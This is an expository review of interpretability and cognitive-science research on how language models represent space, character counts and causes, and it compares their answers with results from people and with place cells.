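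The taxi models had to store one city in their weights. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller task. They arranged 16 places in a four-by-four grid and gave them new two-letter names in each example, so a model had to work out the layout from its prompt. A walk around one block might read "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST". The next name has to be "aa", because the four moves cancel out.

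The researchers trained small transformers, each with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million parameters, on a million such grids. An exploring model learned to predict the next direction and place in random walks of 120 steps. A planning model read a walk that visited every place exactly once, then had to give a shortest path between two of the places. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the planning model on the same kind of problem, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as the context.

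The exploring model generalised best. On five-by-five grids, larger than any in its training, 98.3% of its next steps were correct. The planning model was perfect on its own task but scored zero when the walk it read had any length other than 16. It found 3.6% of the paths that ran straight across a five-by-five grid. Further training on random walks raised this to 78%, but the retrained model averaged only 42% on five-by-five grids and 17% on six-by-six grids.

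Early in a walk, the exploring model strongly favoured going back the way it had come instead of relying on a map. Going back is always a legal move, and after two or three steps the model's predictions were always right. By about 11 steps, the habit of going back had weakened and accuracy had dropped to 71%. Beyond 30 steps, accuracy rose above 96% and the habit had almost disappeared.

Inside the exploring model, a linear probe could read a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.15 in layer 1 and about 0.93 in layer 8 of 12. The directions for the two coordinates were almost at right angles. The model easily passes the test of presence, because the place names are arbitrary and a static word embedding could not locate them. The last two layers instead grouped together places with the same available moves. The planning model did not have a coordinate map. It gave nearly identical activations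 to places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid, perhaps because the walks in its training were so regular.

To test whether each model still needed the original directions, the researchers set the activations at all the earlier direction words to zero, one layer at a time. This should do no harm if the model has already used the directions to compute where everything is. The exploring model, which had to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps, almost always failed when the activations were zeroed in the early layers, but succeeded every time when they were zeroed at layer 8 or later. By then it had evidently moved the information it needed to other tokens. The planning models had to find shortest paths, and their accuracy rose only gradually as the zeroing moved to later layers. They never became fully independent of the directions, even after the extra training on random walks.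 Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the planning models keep computing positions from the path instead of building a map and then consulting it.

In layer 1 of the exploring model, the researchers also copied the activation for a direction from one walk into another. In 97% of trials, the model output the place in the copied direction from its current position. This shows that it uses the directions to update its position. The evidence that it uses the coordinates is less direct. A stronger test would shift a place's activation along the east–west axis in layer 8 and check whether the model outputs the neighbours of the adjacent place.

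The comparison also has a weakness, because the models differed in more than whether they explored. They learned different tasks from walks of different lengths, and the experiment with the missing directions tested them on different problems. The exploring model also never had to plan a route to a goal, which Tolman's shortcut test requires. So the study shows that predicting random walks can produce a map-like code, but not that the code would support shortcuts.

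### Local descriptions and text mazes in 2026

Tolman's rats had to find their way using the cognitive map they were thought to have. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this kind of test by training a model first on a layout and then on routes. The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, and the layout was an invented area 100 km across with 1,024 named places. The model read sentences giving the distance and compass bearing from one place to another, but no coordinates.

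After training on 80% of the pairs, the model estimated the remaining distances with an average error of 0.11%. A nonlinear probe could locate places held back from its own training to within 1.2 km on average, compared with 39 km before the model had read the descriptions. A map should form here because it takes far fewer numbers than memorising every distance. The 1,024 places make 523,776 pairs, each with its own distance, but two coordinates per place, 2,048 numbers in all, are enough to calculate every distance and bearing.

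The model then learned from descriptions of shortest routes. When both places in a new pair had appeared in other routes, it gave exactly the right route 84% of the time. For places that had appeared only in the distance descriptions, it never found the exact route, but it usually headed in roughly the right direction. A model without the earlier training did not, so the layout helped somewhat with planning.

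Xia and colleagues then took 10,000 routes that the model had got right and changed one step in each. When they swapped one road for another, the model chose a valid next road only 12% of the time, and its routes ended 27 km from the destination on average. When they reversed the direction of travel, its routes ended 56 km away. The model recovered better at junctions where the training routes often turned, so it seems to have learned common stretches of the network rather than how all the roads connect. Yet on undisturbed routes, a probe could read the model's position at each step to within about 3 km, so it represented places well even though it could not reliably use this to find a way back.

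In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models with no special training could solve small mazes written as text. They described each maze either as a list of connected squares or as a drawing made of characters, with "#" for a wall. They used 50 mazes of each size. The table shows how often each model gave the correct path when told to reason step by step first.

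| Model | 5 × 5, list | 5 × 5, drawing | 9 × 9, list | 9 × 9, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

For three of the four models, accuracy depended heavily on the format. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lack a robust spatial model that works in any format. But a model could also have trouble working out from rows of characters which squares connect, yet reason well about the maze once it had understood it. The scoring was also strict, since an answer had to match the reference path exactly even though the mazes contained loops and could have more than one good route.

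The researchers also asked the same question about distances twice in one prompt. Gemini and GPT-5-mini worked out the answer again, while Claude sometimes referred back to its earlier analysis. Repeating the work is weak evidence against an internal map, because the models could still read the maze in the prompt.

These results are already dated. All four models are from 2025, and Gemini Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku are the cheaper versions in their families. Li and colleagues did not test the more capable models released during 2026, so we can't tell from their scores whether newer models do better. We can't tell by comparing the scores with GPT-4's failures in 2023 either, because the puzzles were different. Running the same mazes on newer models, in both formats, would be an easy way to find out.

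### Testing a system off its usual route

The taxi models show the risk of judging an AI system by its record on ordinary tasks. An evaluator who checked only complete trips would have approved the shortest-route model, because 99% of its routes were valid. The position probe, which was right 91% of the time, would also have reassured the evaluator. Neither result would have shown that one wrong turn usually made a trip fail.

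An AI agent that issues refunds could fail in the same way. It might handle thousands of normal cases correctly because it has learned the usual sequence of steps, then refund a full order after a colleague has already refunded half of it. Evaluators can look for such failures by interrupting a task and putting the system in a realistic situation that it would not have reached by itself. Developers can include such situations in training, as random walks did for the taxi model. These experiments tested competence, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model's good conduct would also break down in unfamiliar conditions.

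Tolman's tests contributed more to this work than his theory did, but the tests used here also have other sources. Momennejad and colleagues adapted their puzzles from later experiments on people, though they trace the shortcut test back to Tolman. Vafa and colleagues derived their measures from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in computer science, which says that two states of a system are different only if some sequence of moves is possible from one and not from the other. An engineer could also have thought of testing a model with blocked roads without knowing Tolman's work.

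The theory's strongest case comes from the study of exploring and planning models. Tolman's experiments suggest that rats can learn a layout by exploring aimlessly, without a reward. Baumgartner and colleagues had a related reason to expect random walks to encourage a model to form a map, since it would need one to predict the walks well. Their prediction was correct, although it also follows from the statistics of the task. They also drew on research into the hippocampus, but their results are not evidence of place cells or grid cells, because a linear probe for coordinates does not show whether any single unit fires only in one place.

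A system that fails a detour test may still have a map. Wilson and Wilson's volunteers missed the shortcut in the sunburst maze although many could point towards the goal, and Xia and colleagues' model got lost although a probe could read its map. A detour test can show that a system is unreliable away from its usual route, which is often what a safety team most needs to know, but researchers have to look inside the system to find out whether it lacks a map or fails to use one.

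## A language model that counts characters, compared with place cells

A position in a line of text is simpler than a position in a city because a single number describes it, the count of characters so far. Language models need this count to continue text with lines of limited length, such as old emails or source code. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced in unusual detail how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps this count, and compared what they found with the place cells in animals' brains.

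### Breaking a line without seeing it

Suppose each line of a document can have at most 40 characters, and the current line reads "The cook left the roast on a shelf". That is 34 characters, so six are left. The word "today" would just fit, because it takes six characters including the space before it. If the next word is "outside", which takes eight, the line has to end first.

A person typing can see the margin, but a language model receives only a code number for each token, which doesn't show how many letters the token has. The model also has to infer the maximum width from earlier lines. To predict a newline, the character that ends a line, it must count the characters in the line so far, compare that count with the width to find the space left, and judge whether the next word, which it has not yet written, would fit.

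Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

### From token lengths to a position on a curve

If each word in the example is one token, the token lengths are 3, 5, 5, 4, 6, 3, 2 and 6, which add up to 34. Haiku instead estimates the count by assuming about four characters per token, then corrects for unusually short or long tokens. Eight tokens give an estimate of 32. The tokens here average 4.25 characters, so the correction adds 8 × 0.25 = 2.

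Several attention heads, the units that make up an attention step, jointly estimate the character count. One head in the first layer attends to the last newline for about four tokens and pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. It then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must be about eight tokens long, and the head pushes the estimate towards 40 characters, or lower if the tokens are short. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicted the true count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

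The heads' outputs add up to a position on a twisting curve. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay along this curve, and six directions captured 95% of the variation among them.

The researchers first noticed the count through features, the components that a method related to the sparse autoencoder finds in activations. Ten features responded to the count, each over its own range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts two features were active, and features for higher counts had wider ranges.

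Because the ranges overlap, ten features can be much more precise than ten separate bins. Bins of equal size would only show which stretch of 15 characters the count was in, while the relative strength of two neighbouring features also shows where in their overlap the count lies. The ten features were enough to rebuild the average activations for all 150 counts quite closely. Probes trained to read the count were still typically off by about five characters.

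### Why a curve can work better than a straight scale

A linear probe could read the count after the first two layers with an R² of 0.985. Linear probes can also succeed on a curve, as they do with historical years, so this result doesn't show that Haiku uses a single straight scale. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight scale would work poorly for the model.

One reason is that noise would make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish if they were too close together. On a straight scale that starts at zero and has steps of length 1, the activation for 150 would be 150 times as long as the activation for 1. Transformers work poorly with such a range, partly because they repeatedly rescale activations to a standard size. Giving each count its own direction would avoid this problem but require 150 directions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps the counts apart without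 making any activation much longer than the others.

Fitting so many counts into so few dimensions produces a pattern the researchers call ringing. As two counts get further apart, the similarity of their activations falls below zero and then rises a little again. The same pattern appeared in a simulation without text, which placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest.

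The other reason concerns how attention compares quantities. Haiku represents the width at the newline token and the current count at the current token. To compare two tokens, an attention head multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. If each quantity were a single number, the example line would score 34 × 40 = 1,360 with six characters left. A line with 20 of 80 characters used would score 20 × 80 = 1,600, although it has 60 left. The score therefore doesn't show whether the end is near. If the two quantities are angles *x* and *y* on a circle, the same operation gives

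cos *x* cos *y* + sin *x* sin *y* = cos(*x* − *y*),

which depends only on the difference between them.

### Finding the end of the line

A head can detect a particular number of remaining characters by rotating one of the curves before comparing them. Suppose, for simplicity, that counts and widths lie on a flat circle, with consecutive values 6 degrees apart. The count of 34 is at 204 degrees and the width of 40 is at 240. A head that rotates the count by 36 degrees lines them up and produces the highest possible score, 1. The same rotation works for a line with 74 of 80 characters used.

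Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku that align the curve for the character count with the curve for the line width. In Haiku's activations, the cosine similarity between a count and a width never rose much above 0.25. After one of these heads transformed them, the similarity came close to 1 when the width was slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

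One head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its score falls on both sides of its peak. In the simplified example, a head set for 6 remaining characters gives the same score for 2 and 10, but a second head set for 15 gives them different scores.

| Characters left | Score of the head set for 6 | Score of the head set for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
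| 10 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Haiku usually has about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset. One produced similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the others removed the ambiguity.

The model then has to take the next word into account. About 90% of the way through the network, the space left and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a graph. The example line is at (6, 6) if the next word is "today" and at (6, 8) if it is "outside". A straight boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers tested such a boundary on real text. For a random pair of places, one where the line should end and one where it should not, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some errors arose because Haiku had guessed the next word wrongly.

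Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how Haiku handles words that take several tokens, or how it estimates the line width from several earlier lines.

### Interventions and "visual illusions"

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers deleted the curve's six directions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but hardly changed elsewhere. Deleting random directions had little effect.

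They also changed Haiku's count in one prompt, where lines had at most 50 characters. The current line had reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would have brought it to 51. When they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, Haiku's prediction of a newline changed accordingly. Changing the activation along only the six directions was enough. They could also control the prediction by changing Haiku's estimate of how many characters were left in the line.

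The researchers then used the mechanism to fool the model. They found that some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@" in listings of changes to computer code, where it is a delimiter and a sensible place to start counting. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal.

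They tried inserting 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Before the insertions, Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most pairs changed this only moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few pairs disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these were common in code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that disrupted the counting heads' attention more also tended to change the prediction more.

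The illusion also worked when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter. Haiku seemed to measure the line containing "@@" from the "@@" onward. If the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, Haiku chose the other line as shorter.

Few behavioural tests would have included a stray "@@" in ordinary prose. The "@@" result is the most useful part of the study for safety researchers, because it shows how understanding a mechanism can help them find a failure that nobody had seen. The same method might reveal what disrupts a more important component, though line-breaking is unusually easy to check.

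### Replications in other models

The original study covered one model and one task, but several groups have since tested other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested open models on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 78% of the newlines correctly and Pythia-410m predicted 64%. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 20%, although it is several times the size of Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that the difference comes from how much formatted text the models' training data contained.

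The curve was clearest in models that did the task well. The best probe for the count had an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 in GPT-2. The signal peaked later than in Haiku, at layer 5 in Llama and layer 11 in Gemma. T-Tech also found features that each responded to a limited range of counts. The researchers did not intervene on the models.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, mostly within three directions. When they deleted those directions, the model's line breaks became much less accurate, but deleting three random directions didn't have this effect.

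They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where lines should end. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the cleaner helix into the original model, the error was still 12.9. The training had evidently improved something besides the helix, so a cleaner helix does not by itself explain better counting.

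The best evidence that the mechanism is general comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* by Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026). They prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of an exact length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in layer 18 responded over overlapping stretches of the sentence, and their combined output grew as the end approached.

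The same heads helped the model infer lengths. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model usually expected the third string to end at about the shorter length. The target lengths and current positions lay on two aligned curves with the same ringing as in Haiku. In ordinary text, the heads were also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

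Two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study, so this is not an independent replication. But it covers a different company's model and many more tasks.

### Are the features like place cells?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten count features to place cells in an animal running along a track, because each feature responds to one range of character counts, much as a place cell responds to one stretch of the track. They compare the features for the remaining space to boundary cells, which are neurons that fire at particular distances from a wall. They acknowledge that both analogies are imperfect.

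Neuroscience does not seem to have led the team to the discovery, since in their account the comparison with place cells came afterwards. They first used probes to look for a single straight scale and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know that the model represents the count and the width separately. The breakthrough came from features that an unsupervised search had found. A researcher who had started with place cells in mind might have looked for overlapping ranges sooner.

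The successful predictions also came from studying the model itself rather than from the comparison with place cells. After finding one head that rotates the curve, the team correctly predicted there would be others, because a single head could not produce the curvature they saw. The "@@" illusion came from studying what the heads attend to.

Place cells can change their firing pattern when the shape of a space changes, so a bolder use of the analogy would have predicted that count features change with the width of the line. There are hints of this in Haiku. Of three features active at around 20 to 45 characters, one responded at every width, one responded more strongly to wide lines, and one responded more strongly to lines that were nearly full. But nobody appears to have tested this as a prediction from neuroscience.

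The likeness may also come partly from the method. A place cell is a physical unit that researchers can record, while a feature is a direction that an algorithm picks out. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders divided several curves in Llama-3.1-8B, including those for years and days of the week, into local, overlapping pieces. Sparse autoencoders are trained to describe each activation with few features, which encourages each feature to specialise in part of a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found nearly the same ranges with dictionaries of three sizes, so the division is not arbitrary. But all three dictionaries were trained to be sparse, so their agreement does not show that the model itself divides the curve this way.

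*Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) points out that rotating a representation can scramble what each unit responds to without changing which states are similar or how well the system performs. Biological neurons satisfy a further constraint, and under certain conditions this means that the best solution determines how each cell responds. Researchers therefore have more reason to interpret the range of a single place cell than the range of a single direction in a network.

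The mechanisms look different too. *The Role of Grid Cells in Reducing Spatial Aliasing* (2026) presents a computer model of the hippocampus in which place cells receive signals from boundary cells and grid cells, and inhibit one another until each specialises in one location. Haiku's attention heads add their outputs together, and the account of how it counts includes no such competition between features.

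A shared coding problem explains the likeness better. An animal and a language model both need to represent many positions with limited resources, keep neighbouring positions similar and tolerate noise. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of grid cell theories, reports that some theories of efficient coding favour place cells when there are enough neurons to cover the space in sufficient detail. The simulated points on a sphere, which involved neither a brain nor a language model, also reproduced Haiku's ringing. So the resemblance gives little reason to expect other facts about the hippocampus to hold for Haiku.

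Neuroscientists' habit of reading a population of cells together does carry over to language models. A safety researcher who found only the feature for 35 to 55 characters might label it "middle of the line" and miss the counter it belongs to. Bhalla and colleagues warn that steering with a single such feature can push an activation off the curve, so a researcher who wants to change the count should first find the whole family of features.

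## Causal models in people and in networks

Knowing what causes what lets people work out what would happen if something changed, which a ranking, a timeline or a map can't show. Many psychologists think people hold this knowledge as causal models. Language models answer simple questions about causes sensibly, and researchers have compared these answers with people's in some detail. There is much less evidence on whether anything inside a language model corresponds to a causal model.

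### Two causes of one effect

Steven Sloman, Alison Gopnik, Michael Waldmann and other psychologists have argued that people understand the world partly through networks of causes and effects. Researchers draw such a network as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In an example from *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning*, the lights in a house can go out because a fuse has blown or because of a power cut:

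blown fuse → lights out ← power cut

This graph shows more than that the three events tend to occur together. No arrow connects the two causes, so a power cut alone is no reason to suspect the fuse. The arrows also have a direction. Blowing the fuse would put out the lights, but turning off the lights would not blow the fuse.

People are good at making many causal distinctions. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) summarises decades of research as showing that people know intervening on something changes its effects but not its causes, and that they use the timing of events to infer which caused which. Causal structure also affects how people classify things. *Causal reasoning with mental models* describes an experiment in which people's ratings of how well an item fitted a category depended on whether one feature caused several others or several features caused one.

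When two causes share an effect, people can also reason from one cause to the other, which psychologists call explaining away. Suppose that on stormy evenings the fuse blows 10% of the time and the power fails 20% of the time, independently of each other, and that either event always puts out the lights. A hundred stormy evenings would then divide up like this:

| | Power cut | No power cut |
|---|---|---|
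| Fuse blown | 2 evenings, dark | 8 evenings, dark |
| Fuse intact | 18 evenings, dark | 72 evenings, lit |

Before anyone looks at the lights, the chance of a blown fuse is 10%. If the lights go out, only the 28 dark evenings remain possible. The fuse has blown on 10 of them, so the chance rises to 36%. If the neighbours then report a power cut, 20 evenings remain and the fuse has blown on two, so the chance falls back to 10%. If the neighbours still have power, the fuse must have blown.

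Someone who had learned only that dark houses, blown fuses and power cuts tend to occur together would wrongly think a blown fuse more likely after hearing of a power cut.

The size of the effect depends on what else could have put out the lights. Suppose that a loose connection, which nobody has mentioned, also puts them out a quarter of the time, adding 18 dark evenings. The chance of a blown fuse stays at 10% if there is a power cut, but falls to 31% (8 of 26 evenings) if there isn't. The gap shrinks from 90 percentage points to 21.

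### Where people depart from the norm

People do explain away, but less than the causal structure predicts, as Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*. Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann tested this in a 2017 experiment with 48 New York University students, who learned unfamiliar causal relations from economics, sociology and meteorology. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high social mobility. The students rated from 0 to 100 how likely one factor was, given what they knew of the others. When they knew the effect was present, learning whether one cause was present changed their ratings of the other by only about 10 points.

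Some of this caution may be sensible. Rehder and Waldmann didn't say how strong each cause was or whether other causes existed, and someone who suspects a loose connection should explain away less. But this probably doesn't explain all of it. In a similar experiment that Rehder describes, the researchers fitted a correct causal model to each person's ratings and let it include unmentioned causes. People still explained away substantially less than their best-fitting models predicted.

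The students in the 2017 experiment made a second error, known as a Markov violation. When they knew nothing about the effect, they rated one cause as more likely if the other was present, although the graph makes the two independent. People make similar errors with other graphs. For example, if low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high savings, someone who knows that rates are low learns nothing more about the deficit from the savings, but people tend to treat the savings as informative. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists a third known error, conservative inferences, which are judgements too close to the middle of the scale.

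Rehder explains the first two errors with a theory called the mutation sampler. According to the theory, people estimate probabilities by imagining a few possible states of the system, starting from one in which all the factors are present or all are absent. Because they imagine so few states, this starting point makes the factors seem more strongly correlated than they are. It would hardly matter if they imagined thousands.

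The theory also predicts that Markov violations should vanish when one thing promotes another by one route and hinders it by a second, because no state then fits all the relations and people have no obvious place to start. Rehder taught people a system with four causal relations. As predicted, the violations disappeared when one relation was described as preventing its effect, but occurred as usual when all four promoted their effects.

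### The same judgements from language models

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares four language models' answers to Rehder and Waldmann's questions with those of the original 48 students. Each prompt described the causal relations, stated which factors were present or absent, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. The prompts covered 11 kinds of question in all three subject areas. The researchers also fitted a correct causal model to each set of answers, and the last column shows how closely the causal model matched the answers.

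| | Correlation with people's answers | Explaining away | Treats the causes as independent | Correlation with fitted causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | Strongest | Nearly, with a small error in the opposite direction to people's | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | Stronger than people | Closest to independence | 0.89 |
| People | – | Weak | No | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | Reversed | No, with a larger error than people | 0.73 |
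| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | Reversed | No, with a larger error than people | 0.67 |

All four models rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro relied mostly on association. When the effect was present, they treated one cause as evidence for the other. A person would make the same mistake if the lights were out and news of a power cut made them think a blown fuse was more likely.

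The comparison between the students and the models is imperfect. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their ratings towards the middle, and they could see a diagram of the causes throughout. The models also seemed to draw more on prior knowledge of economics, society and the weather. They treated the two causes as differing in strength, which the students hardly did.

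Newer models resemble people less. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, put the same questions to more than 20 models. Most explained away more strongly than people and treated the causes as independent, and only a minority made the human error about independence. The researchers described each model's answers with a formula for the probability of the effect,

1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁)^*C*₁ (1 − *m*₂)^*C*₂,

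where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are 1 for a cause that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The values *m*₁ and *m*₂ show how reliably each cause works, and *b* is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. In the example of the lights, both causes always work, so *m*₁ and *m*₂ are 1. Adding the loose connection raises *b* from 0 to 0.25.

The average of *m*₁ and *m*₂, minus *b*, measures how completely the stated causes account for the effect. For the lights, this score is 1 without the loose connection and 0.75 with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1, and most models scored higher than people. This means that most models treated the causes in the prompt as nearly the only ones, while people allowed for others.

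A safety team that expected human errors would therefore have looked for the wrong ones in most of these models. It may need to look for the opposite errors instead. For example, an AI agent investigating why a payment system failed might rule out a second possible cause as soon as it found evidence for the first, and never consider a third. Dettki and colleagues warn that strict rule-following may fail where uncertainty is unavoidable. They also note that they didn't tell the models whether to consider other causes, so the models may have considered only the causes in the prompt. The same models might consider other causes when investigating a real failure.

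Psychology contributes good questions about causal reasoning, along with human answers to compare with those of networks. The standard for judging the answers came largely from work on probability and AI by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others.

None of this shows how the models arrive at their answers. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models absorb causal relations from the way scientists write about them, without experimenting. Recalling facts can't explain everything, because Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost the same way when random strings replaced the names of the factors, though the prompts still stated what caused what. A formula with a few adjustable numbers can fit a model's 11 kinds of answer even if nothing inside the network resembles the formula.

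### Two meanings of "causal"

Interpretability papers often report "causal" evidence, but the word usually refers to the researchers' interventions. Weekdays do not cause one another, so steering an activation from Monday to Thursday can show that the model uses that activation, but not that the model represents one thing as a cause of another.

Recent papers are often explicit about what they mean by "causal". *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses "causal probing" to mean intervening on a hidden representation. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), which is about improving reasoning in languages with little training text, limits its causal claims to interventions within a trained model.

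The two meanings are easiest to confuse when the representation is a graph. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a language model read long sequences of steps through a set of items arranged as either a grid or a ring. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that separated grids from rings. Adding it to the activations for a ring moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way towards those for a grid, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Copying activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt also made the model favour grid connections that did not appear in the ring prompt. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the graph, but the lines in that graph connect neighbours, not causes and effects.

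There is much less evidence for causal organisation inside language models than for representations of time and space. Researchers have decoded dates and places from many models, and sometimes steered them. No comparable study appears to have recovered a graph of causes and effects from a language model's activations.

A convincing study would need to intervene on a model's representation of a cause. Researchers might find where a model represents that a blown fuse puts out the lights, and remove that link. The model should then stop predicting darkness when someone deliberately blows the fuse, but still predict it after a power cut. If the model only became less likely to mention fuses, the researchers would have found an association rather than a causal link.

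### A diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A medical diagnosis may be the closest thing to a causal model that anyone has traced inside a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku as a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom to check for.

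Haiku's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which the prompt didn't name. To find out how Haiku reached these answers, the researchers built a simplified version of the network in which 30 million features performed part of the computation, and traced which features influenced which. Features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next. The preeclampsia features activated features for its other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were also active.

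This trace describes the simplified network, so the researchers tested it in Haiku itself by suppressing the preeclampsia features. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms became less active, and Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. Haiku thus used a representation of an unnamed disease to choose its question. A doctor who ruled out preeclampsia might also suspect the gallbladder, just as someone who rules out a power cut suspects the fuse.

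However, the arrows in the trace show which features influence other features, not what causes what in the patient. Preeclampsia causes high blood pressure, but the trace runs from blood pressure to preeclampsia, as one would expect when a system infers a disease from its signs. A network that had learned only which medical terms occur together could produce the same trace. Researchers could test whether the model represents the direction of causation by asking it to predict the effect of an intervention, which the case study did not do. For example, lowering the patient's blood pressure with a drug would not cure her preeclampsia, so a model that represents the direction of causation should still predict the other symptoms.

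Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the patient had textbook symptoms and that they chose to present cases in which the method had worked. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a harder case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. His swollen ankles and breathlessness activated features for heart failure, as they should. But features for a second diagnosis, acute coronary syndrome, received only weak input from his symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether Haiku was weighing both diagnoses. More generally, they found that Haiku seemed to use many rules of thumb at once, some less medically sound than others.

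*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* located where five models process knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama3.3-70B, this happened mostly in the first half of the layers. The location doesn't show whether the models represent a disease as the cause of its symptoms.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Physics offers a stricter test, because researchers know the true causes. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicted the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

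Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as sequences of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998, judging by the errors the researchers report. But the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, so it had learned a great deal about how planets move.

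The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, giving it only a small sample of the true forces. If it had already organised what it knew around Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas looked for the law behind them in five samples of solar systems and found five different laws, none of which made sense. In one, the force depended only on the mass of one of the two bodies. When a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure found the correct law every time:

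*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them.

A related result for the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead keep what they need to predict the next move and lose other details of the board. When researchers trained game-playing networks to draw the current board, the drawings were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

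The researchers also gave a small version of the force problem to three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and 10 force values, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not say the values were forces, so the models may have learned Newton's law and failed to connect it to the task.

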